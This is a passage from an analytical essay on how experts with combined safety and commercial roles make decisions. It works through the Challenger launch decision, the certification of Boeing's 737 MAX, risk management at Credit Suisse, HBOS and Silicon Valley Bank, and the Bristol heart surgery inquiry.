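The engineers' case had gaps. Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify the danger. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice-chairman, later asked Lund what was conservative about 53°F, given that the flight at that temperature had shown leakage past the rings. Lund pointed out that ten motors fired at temperatures between those of the two launches with leakage had shown none.

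The discussion that night centred on the flights with leaks. Nobody on the call seems to have compared all the flights, which would have given Lund a much better answer to Mulloy. The Rogers Commission later found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was only about 1 in 300.

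At about 10.30, Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah took half an hour. About ten engineers were there with four executives: Kilminster, Lund, Cal Wiggins, who ran the space division, and Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president in charge of the Utah operation. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the cold flight and the warm one. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening.

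The managers found one new argument. In earlier tests, O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut away about three times as much rubber as the January 1985 flight had burned off. Kilminster said this was the only data they had not already discussed with NASA. But the engineers were mainly worried that a cold ring would move too slowly to seal. Mason admitted that the tests had not used a moving joint and that no test had measured the timing in such cold.

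Mason then asked only the executives for their decision, because he already knew the engineers would not be unanimous. Lund hesitated. In Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), Russell recalls that everything seemed to depend on Lund, who represented both management and engineering. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted to launch. Mason did not ask Russell, who had been wondering whether he would have the courage to say no.

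Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. NASA wanted this in writing. McDonald, who would normally have spoken for the company at the launch site, refused to sign, so Kilminster signed instead.

### Why Lund changed his recommendation

The commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked Lund why he seemed to have changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he had found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. He told the commission "I should have detected that, but I did not", and said he had realised only several days later that the question had changed.

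Suppose that Lund thought there was a 10% chance of disaster. Thiokol would recommend a delay if he had to show that the launch was safe, and a launch if he had to show that the rocket would explode, because he could show neither. The recommendation could change even if his estimate stayed at 10% and he had no bonus at stake, unlike the bicycle engineer who launched at a risk of 3%.

Other answers suggest that his beliefs did shift. Lund told the commission's staff that NASA's reaction made him think about what he had missed. He said he had great confidence in the NASA people he worked with, and no longer felt able to say that temperature was a factor. Yet he agreed that he would have refused to launch at 9 or 10°F (about −12°C). He apparently still believed that cold could be dangerous, but was less sure that 29°F was cold enough to be dangerous. When Rogers suggested that he had decided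 to take a chance, Lund disagreed and said there had been a rationale for going ahead.

Lund was testifying four weeks after seven people died, so he had a strong motive to describe his decision as an honest mistake. But his explanation isn't very flattering, since it implies that the head of engineering lost track of the question he was answering. It also fits the testimony of McDonald, Boisjoly and Russell, who all said that they had felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, and that this was the opposite of normal practice. Mulloy denied this reversal and said he would question the basis of any recommendation, whether it was for or against launching.

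Mason said he meant the remark about hats only as a call for judgement, because Thiokol lacked the data to calculate how fast a cold ring would move. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers are entitled to hear their engineers and then decide. But how a rubber ring behaves in the cold is still an engineering question when the data are poor, and Lund was the only one of the four executives whose job was to speak for engineering. When Rogers asked whether the remark had put pressure on a subordinate to change his mind, Mason said he hoped not, "but it could be interpreted that way".

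Money is a possible motive, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. According to Michigan Public, Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. Mason testified that cost did not affect the decision and that nobody discussed the schedule in the private meeting, though he said the company was proud to have supported every launch so far. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly later recalled Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. If he did, the managers may have been less sure of the new argument than they later sounded.

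Lund's position also can't be the whole explanation, because McDonald had a combined role too. He testified that he was responsible for the boosters' technical performance, cost and schedule, a more explicit mixture than anything in Lund's title. He still refused to sign, then gave NASA three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the rough seas that had driven away the booster recovery ships. He told them he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. But McDonald was in Florida, 2,000 miles from Mason, and somebody else could sign in his place, while Lund had to answer in front of his boss after two colleagues had already said yes.

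### Did anyone trade safety for schedule?

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. On this reading, Lund gave way to commercial pressure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the people involved followed NASA's accepted rules and did not knowingly trade safety for schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen damage to the O-rings, studied it, and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made the next decision to fly seem more reasonable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. By the time of the teleconference, a worry about cold that no one had quantified looked like weak evidence against a long record of approved flights.

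Mulloy's testimony supports her on an important point. He said that after the sooty launch in January 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might suffer the same damage but was still safe to launch. A year later, Thiokol wanted to forbid any launch colder than the January 1985 one. Mulloy found this surprising, and would have had reason to even if he hadn't cared about the schedule. Boisjoly had also accepted continued flights under normal conditions, because he thought the second ring would seal in time.

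But Vaughan's account explains Mulloy's conduct better than Lund's. Years of accepted damage can explain why NASA demanded strong evidence for a new limit, though not why Thiokol withdrew its recommendation after hearing that NASA would not launch against it. Mason could not remember Thiokol ever having advised against a launch that NASA wanted, so the company had no routine to follow. Neither reading requires anyone to have believed that the crew would probably die.

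Part of the failure came after Lund's vote, when Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at Marshall, decided not to pass the dispute up to the senior shuttle managers. The officials in overall charge of the launch never heard that Thiokol had at first advised against it. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission put most of the blame on Marshall's communications and management, and *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, says that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. It suggests better channels for dissent as the remedy. If Vaughan is right, better channels won't be enough, because people can pass on a warning accurately and still agree that the risk is acceptable.

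### NASA's technical authority

NASA changed its launch process after Challenger so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident board found that organisational barriers had again blocked safety information and stifled professional disagreement.

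The board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Before the Challenger accident, waivers had allowed the shuttle to keep flying despite the O-ring problem. In July 1985 NASA had placed a launch constraint on the booster joints, a formal block on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. Mulloy, who was responsible for delivering the boosters, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Under the board's proposal, he would have had to persuade someone with no responsibility for the schedule to grant each waiver.

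Hardy's part in the teleconference suggests that a separate reporting line is not enough by itself. He worked in Marshall's engineering directorate, outside Mulloy's project office. Mulloy testified that he could not have decided to launch without Hardy's recommendation, so in practice Hardy had something close to a veto. Yet Hardy agreed with Mulloy about the data. He had managed the booster project himself from 1974 to 1982, so he was judging a design he had helped bring into service. The Basel Committee's rule that risk staff should not oversee activities they used to run would have kept him out of the decision.

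Early reviews of the technical authority were favourable but limited. In 2005 the task group that checked NASA's preparations to fly again accepted its plan for the new authority, before anyone could see how well it would work. That year, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer simulation of it. In most runs the authority kept risk under control for a long time, but in others it began well and then lost its influence, and risk rose sharply. The simulation modelled the version with warrant holders, which NASA soon replaced.

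The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and all the crews came home. But it had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. Russell, who has been speaking to NASA's launch teams since April 2025, told Michigan Public that people in the programmes still face the same pressures.

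### Boeing's certifying employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing has done this since 2009 under an Organization Designation Authorization. The company selects and manages the employees, known as unit members, and the FAA supervises the unit as a whole. A unit member checks whether a design or a finished aircraft meets the regulations and can refuse to approve it. In this role the member works for the public, but Boeing pays the member's salary, and many members have also had ordinary engineering duties at the company.

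Their veto did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the aircraft was approved and published its final report in September 2020.

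The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In 2013, other staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an employee acting for the FAA agreed.

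Unlike Lund's, these cases involved no dramatic reversal. The employees may have thought the software was safe, or that somebody else would report the problem, or that reporting it would damage their careers. A veto is of little use if the person who holds it doesn't see that a piece of information calls for one, and the FAA can make little use of its veto if the information stays inside the company.

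Boeing had some evidence before the crashes that its certifying employees felt pressured. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee treated this as evidence of a conflict of interest built into the system. The survey doesn't show how often employees gave in to the pressure. The true share who faced it could be lower than 39%, because people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, or higher, because certifiers who had stopped noticing the pressure would have answered no.

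In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in appointing unit members, whom the company had previously chosen, and required the agency to assign advisers whom members could contact directly. It also made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with unit members' work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving members other duties that conflict with certification, so the Act in effect restricts combined roles as well as bad behaviour by managers.

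The Act also set up a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and through the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. A certifier with a clear legal right to refuse an aircraft could therefore still depend on Boeing for pay rises. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

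In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in civil penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the agency said, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

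The small size of the penalty is itself a problem. The FAA said it had applied the maximum the law allowed, but Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so the company takes in $3.1 million roughly every 25 minutes. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments, a weak penalty led people to treat a decision as a business matter. A manager with a late aircraft could treat interference the same way, although a public finding of interference may hurt Boeing more than the fine does.

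The unit member who judged the 737 MAX unfit to deliver was right and needed protection from colleagues who wanted a different conclusion. Secure pay and a supervisor at the FAA instead of Boeing would help someone in that position. These protections would have helped Lund less if his own account is true, because he had stopped asking whether the launch was safe. He needed someone outside the argument to ask him that question again before he voted.

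## Bank inquiries: HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Large banks already employ risk staff to check whether other people's decisions are safe. Inquiries into failures at HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank describe what happened to those staff. The Credit Suisse investigators could also read the emails that risk staff wrote while they still had time to act.

### HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001, failed on 1 October 2008, when it first needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated in its report, *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent even if it had never run short of cash.

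Before it collapsed, HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, who had raised warnings inside the bank. His successor had a commercial background. A review cleared the bank over the dismissal, but that doesn't show whether Moore's warnings were right. Nor does the collapse, because a head of regulatory risk watches mainly for breaches of the regulators' rules, and bad loans can sink a bank that breaks none of them. As at Fraser Bank, a different person now held the role, so HBOS could have become less cautious after Moore left without any expert changing their mind.

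The Commission focused more on the people above the risk staff and, according to RTÉ, held the chairman and two former chief executives primarily responsible. Bright Law's *Case study* quotes the Commission's finding that HBOS gave its divisions considerable independence, and that senior executives at the centre did not challenge the three loss-making divisions enough. The Commission also thought that the bank's leaders sincerely saw HBOS as a conservative institution, and that some still did in 2013. That belief would have given them little reason to listen to a risk department.

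The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), didn't make up for this. In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), its two successors concluded that the FSA had trusted banks' senior managers and control functions too much and tested them too little. The FSA apparently made the same mistake as a trader who worries less about risk once the bank has someone monitoring it.

### A salesman in charge of risk at Credit Suisse

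In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos, which invested the money of its owner, Bill Hwang, bet on share prices through swaps. The bank paid Archegos when a share rose, and Archegos paid the bank when the share fell. The bank bought the shares to offset what it might owe, so it would lose money only if prices fell and Archegos could not pay. It held a deposit from Archegos, called margin, to protect against that risk.

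A law firm wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after the bank's board hired it to investigate. The firm conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. The report describes two teams that were supposed to control the risk. The first-line team was inside the business that served hedge funds, and its head reported to the head of that business. The second-line team, the credit risk department, was independent of the business.

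The head of the first team died in an accident in February 2020. To replace him, the business chose a managing director who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had never held a risk job. Archegos had been one of his clients, and he remained its main contact after he took over the risk team.

The bank had already cut Archegos's margins on new swaps in 2019, at Archegos's request, from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars when the shares rose in value. A 7.5% margin on $100 million of shares is $7.5 million, which covers only 3.75% of their value if the shares double. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps was 5.9%.

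Archegos exceeded the bank's own risk limits early. One limit capped potential exposure at $20 million. Potential exposure was an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes, and it reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million in August. Both risk teams distrusted these figures, with some reason, because the bank had changed its method in January and the new one had produced errors. But they trusted a second measure, the loss in a simulated market crash, and in July that was $828 million against a limit of $250 million.

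The new head of the first team asked the credit risk department to test Archegos against a milder crash, in which share prices in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. He argued that the shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The department agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. Early in 2021 the bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million. At about the same time, it lowered Archegos's credit rating to a grade for which its own guidance capped potential exposure at $10 million.

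### What happened to the warnings

On 3 September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that he no longer considered the first team reliable. He wrote that the people he trusted to stand up to the sales staff had left and that the team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". His supervisor agreed. They asked the team what it was doing about Archegos and heard that it was making progress.

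A month later the same analyst asked colleagues in Britain to raise a limit for Archegos. The British subsidiary that held the swaps capped the potential loss from Archegos in a severe crash at $400 million, but that potential loss had reached $799 million. His request for a temporary limit of $900 million was approved. He had written on behalf of his department, with his supervisor and his supervisor's boss copied in, that it had no concerns about Archegos's ability to pay. The department also argued that a sudden increase in margins could irreversibly damage the relationship with the client.

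The analyst had no sales target and worked outside the business. He had probably not changed his mind about Archegos, because he was warning his superiors about it again by early 2021. He seems to have been speaking for a department that had adopted the business's arguments. According to the Credit Suisse report, more senior risk staff did not back their juniors with any urgency. A separate reporting line protects an expert from the sales department, but not from a boss who shares its views.

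Credit Suisse also had a committee for cases like this, set up after it lost $214 million on another hedge fund in March 2020 and co-chaired by the investment bank's own chief risk officer (CRO). The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadlines. One member later told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth".

In February 2021 Credit Suisse's software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe $3 billion more in margin if its swaps followed the rules that already applied to its other trades. The head of the first team had an analyst write easier rules, which reduced the increase to about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he gave the $3 billion figure to the credit risk department. He recalled telling the analyst that the terms had to be competitive with other banks'.

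When the committee met again on 8 March, it learned that Archegos had bets worth more than $20 billion with the bank, while the next largest client had $5 billion. It decided to ask Archegos for $250 million if talks about the new rules made no progress within about a week, but never collected the money. Archegos cancelled three calls about the rules and meanwhile asked for $2.4 billion of spare margin back. Both risk teams approved every payment, believing that the bank had no legal right to refuse. But the bank did have the right to demand new margin at three days' notice, and the investigators saw no sign that anyone considered doing so.

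The bank earned $17.4 million from Archegos in 2020. At that rate, the bank would have needed more than 300 years to earn back the loss.

Self-interest is only one possible explanation. The investigators found no fraud or ill intent, and thought the staff responsible had either ignored the risks or lacked the competence to understand them. Cost-cutting had also left both teams understaffed. The first team's analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients, compared with 15 to 20 in his previous job.

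The case of the first team's head is also closer to a selection effect than to a post corrupting an expert, because he arrived with a salesman's outlook and no training in risk. He did have a combined role as well, though, since he kept the client. The investigators complained that his career in marketing had not prepared him to manage risk, but they did not say that people from the business can never make good risk managers.

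The board commissioned the report and had an interest in its conclusion that nobody had told the board. Former executives have disputed parts of the report, according to *Archegos revisited*, an article on the trade website Risk.net. But the Swiss regulator, FINMA, reached similar conclusions two years later. *Archegos* (2023), a summary of FINMA's findings, reports that the bank repeatedly raised limits that Archegos had exceeded, and that the executive board did not know about a position worth more than half of the group's equity.

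### The chief risk and compliance officer

Lara Warner, the group's chief risk officer, also had a commercial background. She began as a share analyst and was later finance chief and operating chief of the investment bank, according to Milken Institute's *Lara Warner*. She became head of compliance in 2015 and chief risk officer in early 2019. In July 2020 the bank merged the compliance and risk jobs (Nicodemus, 2020). A person close to the chief executive told the Financial Times that the merger was meant to save money on duplicated systems.

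The *Financial Times* article *How Credit Suisse rolled the dice on risk management — and lost* is the main source for the criticism of her. Current and former staff said she and other executives wanted risk and compliance to be "more commercial" and more closely aligned with the traders and dealmakers. They also said she removed more than 20 senior risk managers, and one person described a sense of fear. The article doesn't name these sources, and she may have dismissed or overruled some of them.

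Official findings support parts of the story. According to the Financial Times, Warner personally overruled risk managers in October 2020 when they advised against a $160 million loan to Greensill Capital, a finance company that collapsed the following March. FINMA (2023) confirms that a senior manager overruled the risk manager responsible for the loan, who had recommended refusing it, but does not name the senior manager. The law firm's investigators found that 37 of the 94 managing directors in the risk department left between 2019 and March 2021, most of them involuntarily. They treated this as part of the bank's cost-cutting and did not mention a purge of dissenters.

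Warner declined to comment to the Financial Times. A person close to the bank told the newspaper that she did not want the risk department to be an "academic ivory tower" that dismissed business out of hand, and wanted ambitious people to see it as a good place to work. These are respectable aims, and Anette Mikes found that risk officers who keep their distance can end up with no say in strategy. Neither the Financial Times nor FINMA gives Warner's reasons for approving the Greensill loan, so we cannot tell whether she thought the risk was small or thought it was worth taking.

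By her account, she also learned of both disasters late. A spokeswoman told Neghaiwi (2021) that Warner had only one week's notice that insurance behind Greensill's loans might lapse. According to the law firm's report, the group CRO recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March 2021, after it had told the bank it could not pay. If so, she made no judgement about Archegos that a commercial outlook could have distorted. Such an outlook could still have mattered indirectly if her staff had learned that she didn't welcome objections.

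She left the bank that April. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

A separate case dates from her time in compliance. In March 2025 the Swiss finance ministry fined her 100,000 francs for failing to report a suspicious payment linked to a loan scandal in Mozambique. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Risk Chief Has Swiss Criminal Case Dismissed*, a court threw out the fine in 2026 because the time limit had passed, but said she had intentionally broken her duty to report. Her lawyer called the fine baseless and said it blamed her for decisions she had not made, which FINMA had reviewed in 2016 without objecting. The ministry appealed, according to Revill's *Swiss government appeals move to scrap money laundering fine*. *Mozambique in Bellinzona* (Pycraft, 2026) had not established a final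 outcome by 29 November 2026.

### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money. Within days, reporters noticed that the bank had lacked a chief risk officer for much of the previous year. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023).

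Silicon Valley Bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a CRO, so the vacancy doesn't explain those purchases. But interest rates rose steeply while the post was empty, and a new CRO could have pressed the bank to sell some bonds or insure against higher rates. Either would have cost money, and nobody can say whether the other executives would have agreed.

The gap in the CRO role may have mattered more for a smaller decision. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* notes that in April 2022, at about the time Izurieta stepped back, the bank hired a consultant to produce a report that judged its deposits safer than before. A CRO would have been the obvious person to question that judgement.

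None of the four main conclusions in the Federal Reserve's (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank mentioned the missing chief risk officer. The first was that the bank's board and management had failed to manage their risks, and the other three concerned the Federal Reserve's own supervision and rules. Giving the vacancy so little prominence seems about right, because an empty post is better evidence of how little the bank's leaders worried about risk than of why the bank failed.

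The bank's former finance chief defended its decisions at a trial over the US deposit insurer's claims of mismanagement. He testified that regulators had consistently rated the bank satisfactory and that it had taken expert advice, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*. In March 2026 the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* reported that the Federal Reserve had hired an outside firm to look at the failure again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as quick and limited in scope. The new review is mostly about supervision, so it may add little about the vacancy.

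### The rule against combined roles

In 2015 the Basel Committee adopted the principle that a bank's CRO should have no revenue-generating role, as the theory of incentives would recommend.

These three failures don't test the rule very well. HBOS collapsed seven years before the Committee adopted the rule, and Silicon Valley Bank's problem in 2022 was that it had no chief risk officer. Credit Suisse is the most informative, because it lost $5.5 billion even though it had, on paper, kept risk apart from revenue. Warner's post covered risk and compliance, which are both control functions.

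The rule didn't cover what went wrong at the bank. It applies to the CRO, but the man who ran the first team worked inside the business, as he was supposed to. The rule also restricts which duties a person can hold at the same time, but not the careers they had before or hope to have next. A CRO who has spent years in an investment bank, or who believes that the risk department should help the business grow, can still satisfy it.

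Credit Suisse also combined posts in a way unrelated to revenue, by making the investment bank's CRO the CRO of the British subsidiaries as well. The investigators pointed out that two senior risk officers could have overseen Archegos's swaps, one for the business and one for the subsidiary, instead of one person in both roles.

There seems to be no published study of whether the principle made banks safer. The nearest evidence is the research on American banks that were legally required to appoint a CRO, which found no clear benefit. But that study looked at whether banks had a CRO, not whether the CRO also had a revenue target.

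### Making risk officers personally answerable

By 2013 Britain had penalised only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. RTÉ reported that the Commission's chairman found this surprising. *Report into the FSA’s enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (Green, 2015) examined why the regulator had pursued so few people, and recommended that its successors consider investigating other former senior managers. Green told the Treasury Committee that enforcement staff had been afraid of losing cases against senior bankers, and that before investigating, they had asked whether they would win.

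The Commission recommended a new system, the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016. Each senior manager, including the CRO, has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Littleton Chambers (2020), a group of barristers, describes HBOS as a justification for the regime.

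Archegos was a difficult test of the regime, because the loss fell on Credit Suisse's London entity but most of the events took place in New York. The British regulator fined the bank £87 million. But according to an editor's note in *Archegos revisited*, the regulator found that the London executives in charge of the hedge fund business had met their responsibilities under the regime, and that staff in New York had been responsible for managing the risk. The regime may have worked properly by clearing people who were not at fault, but it did not stop the loss.

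Personal accountability should make a risk officer more willing to refuse, since a failure now has personal consequences for the officer. It has less effect on an officer who sincerely believes the client is sound, as the head of the first team at Credit Suisse may have. It could also backfire if officers are less likely to be held responsible for a danger they never heard about than for one they heard about and misjudged. The British regime limits this problem by judging managers on whether they took reasonable steps, which can include arranging to be told about dangers.

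Ignorance is a better defence under Swiss law, because FINMA can ban someone from the industry only if it proves that the person's own breach of duty caused a serious violation. Seniority alone is not enough. FINMA issued about 60 bans between 2014 and early 2023. In February 2023 it ordered Credit Suisse to write down the responsibilities of its roughly 600 most senior managers, and to impose penalties such as bonus cuts on those who failed to organise their areas to prevent misconduct. UBS rescued Credit Suisse the following month, so the order had almost no time to change how the bank behaved.

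## Medical inquiries and court rulings: hospital and insurer medical directors

Britain held doctors personally answerable for their conduct long before it did the same for bankers. The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the country's register of doctors and can strike doctors off it, whoever employs them. Until the late 1990s it was unclear how far this power covered what a doctor did as a manager. A case from the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many children were dying after heart surgery, settled the question. The hospital's chief executive was a doctor, and its medical director was one of the surgeons.

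### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the hospital in 1988 and soon began to worry that the children's heart operations took too long and that too many patients died. In 1990 he wrote about this to John Roylance, a former radiologist who managed the local hospitals. Roylance became chief executive when they formed a trust in 1991. Bolsin said that the senior surgeon, James Wisheart, was angry with him for writing to Roylance.

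Wisheart, one of the surgeons, became medical director in 1992, so a doctor who doubted the surgeons' results was supposed to raise the matter with him. Bolsin and a colleague instead collected figures on the operations, and Bolsin showed them to other senior doctors, including Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery. In 1994 Bolsin gave data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health, who filed it without reading it.

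In January 1995 Janardan Dhasmana, the unit's other children's heart surgeon, planned to operate on a small boy called Joshua Loveday, whose two main arteries were attached to the wrong sides of his heart. When the doctors involved met the evening before, Bolsin objected but the others agreed to go ahead. Angelini and Doyle both raised the operation with Roylance, who left the decision to the clinicians. Joshua died during the operation.

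The hospital then asked two outside specialists, Stuart Hunter and Marc de Leval, to review the unit. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry quotes their view that nobody could determine the cause of the poor results in one type of operation, and that it would be shortsighted to blame surgical skill alone. A new surgeon arrived from Melbourne that year, and death rates fell sharply.

Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, later led the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, a public inquiry into the period from 1984 to 1995. Its report, *Learning from Bristol* (2001), concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies under one died after heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. The death rate in that age group was probably about double the rate elsewhere.

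Wisheart had reasons to think the surgery would improve. New operations take practice, and some of the children were very ill. The small number of operations also made the deaths easier to explain away. Suppose one in four babies dies after an operation even when the surgeon is good. That surgeon would still lose at least three of the first five patients about 10% of the time, so a bad start could be due to chance. In one series of Wisheart's operations that the GMC examined, nine of 15 patients died. At a risk of one in four, that many deaths would occur by chance in only about one series in 240, although the GMC had chosen the series because it looked bad.

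Wisheart had to judge when bad luck stopped being a good explanation for his results, somewhere between the fifth patient and the fifteenth, and his answer would decide whether he went on operating. He had no launch date to meet, and he could have been biased without a bonus. His unit did have funding to lose, because Bristol was one of a few hospitals that received special government money to operate on babies' hearts. But a surgeon's wish to believe in his own competence is probably enough to explain most of what he did.

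Roylance had not performed the operations, and it isn't clear that he ever formed a view of how dangerous they were. He believed clinicians should solve clinical problems, and preferred them to bring him solutions. Amanda Goodall argues that doctors run hospitals well because they understand the work, but this holds only if they use what they know. As a radiologist, Roylance was not an expert on heart surgery, but he could have understood a table of death rates and asked someone outside Bristol to check it.

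Roylance may even have felt that deferring was the professional thing to do. Doctors dislike managers who interfere in treatment, and many lay managers would have hesitated to overrule a senior surgeon. Letting his specialists carry on was no safer than overriding them, as Thiokol's managers did with their engineers, because in his case the specialists were wrong.

### Roylance's defence

The GMC opened its hearings in October 1997 and examined 53 operations on children, 29 of whom died afterwards. In June 1998 it found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

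The case against Roylance was that several people had warned him about the death rate, and he had neither taken adequate steps to find out whether they were right nor intervened before Joshua Loveday's operation. He appealed to the Privy Council, a panel of senior judges that then heard appeals from the GMC. Medical Law Reports' *Roylance v General Medical Council* (1999) lists the issues, which included whether the chairman of the GMC's committee had appeared biased and whether striking Roylance off was too harsh. The most important question here is what counts as professional misconduct outside clinical work.

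Roylance argued that he had acted as a manager. He had not treated any of the children, and running a hospital doesn't require a medical degree. If a non-doctor had held his post and done the same, the GMC could not have disciplined them.

The judges rejected this argument. They said misconduct includes failures to act as well as actions. The GMC can punish misconduct only if it is serious and linked to the profession of medicine, but the link can exist even when the doctor is not treating anybody. Roylance owed the patients one duty of care as chief executive and another as a registered doctor, which he kept when he became an executive. Ignoring warnings about children's deaths in his own hospital was linked closely enough to medicine for the GMC to punish it.

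Casemine's *Duty and Accountability*, a legal commentary, calls the case pivotal for doctors in dual roles. A British doctor who becomes an executive still has a doctor's professional duties. This principle is almost the reverse of what Jerry Mason told Robert Lund before the Challenger launch, which was to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

The judges ruled that Roylance, as a doctor, had to take credible warnings seriously, find out whether they were true, and protect patients in the meantime. They did not require him to know more about arterial surgery than the surgeons did, or make him responsible for every death in his hospital.

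As Roylance correctly pointed out, it also means that if two chief executives ignore the same warning, only the one with a medical qualification can lose a licence over it. The judges answered that a doctor has accepted duties that other managers haven't. That is fair to the doctor, but it does little for patients in a hospital whose chief executive isn't a doctor.

### Doctors who refuse payment

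Medical directors at American health insurers save the company money when they deny coverage, so caution about spending can conflict with caution about the patient's health.

Linda Peeno, a doctor who had reviewed claims for the insurer Humana, told a congressional subcommittee in May 1996 that she had caused a man's death. In 1987 she had refused to approve a heart transplant for the man, whom she had never met, and saved the company about half a million dollars. She said that nobody had ever held her accountable for the decision and that it had helped her career. Her colleagues, she said, kept telling her she was only denying payment, not care.

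Tenbrunsel and Messick think this kind of language helps people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. The distinction between payment and care is real for a cheap blood test, which a patient can pay for, but it matters much less for a heart transplant. Peeno's testimony also fits the economic theory, since by her account the insurer rewarded the refusal. She didn't describe coming to believe that the man could do without a new heart.

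Peeno was by then a critic of the industry, and she regretted the decision, which she had made nine years earlier. When a documentary used her testimony in 2007, Humana replied that she had been a part-time contractor and that the man's policy did not cover heart transplants. Peeno disputed the company's account. If Humana was right about the policy, the refusal depended on the wording of a contract. A clerk could then have made the decision, and a doctor's signature would have made a commercial decision look like a medical one.

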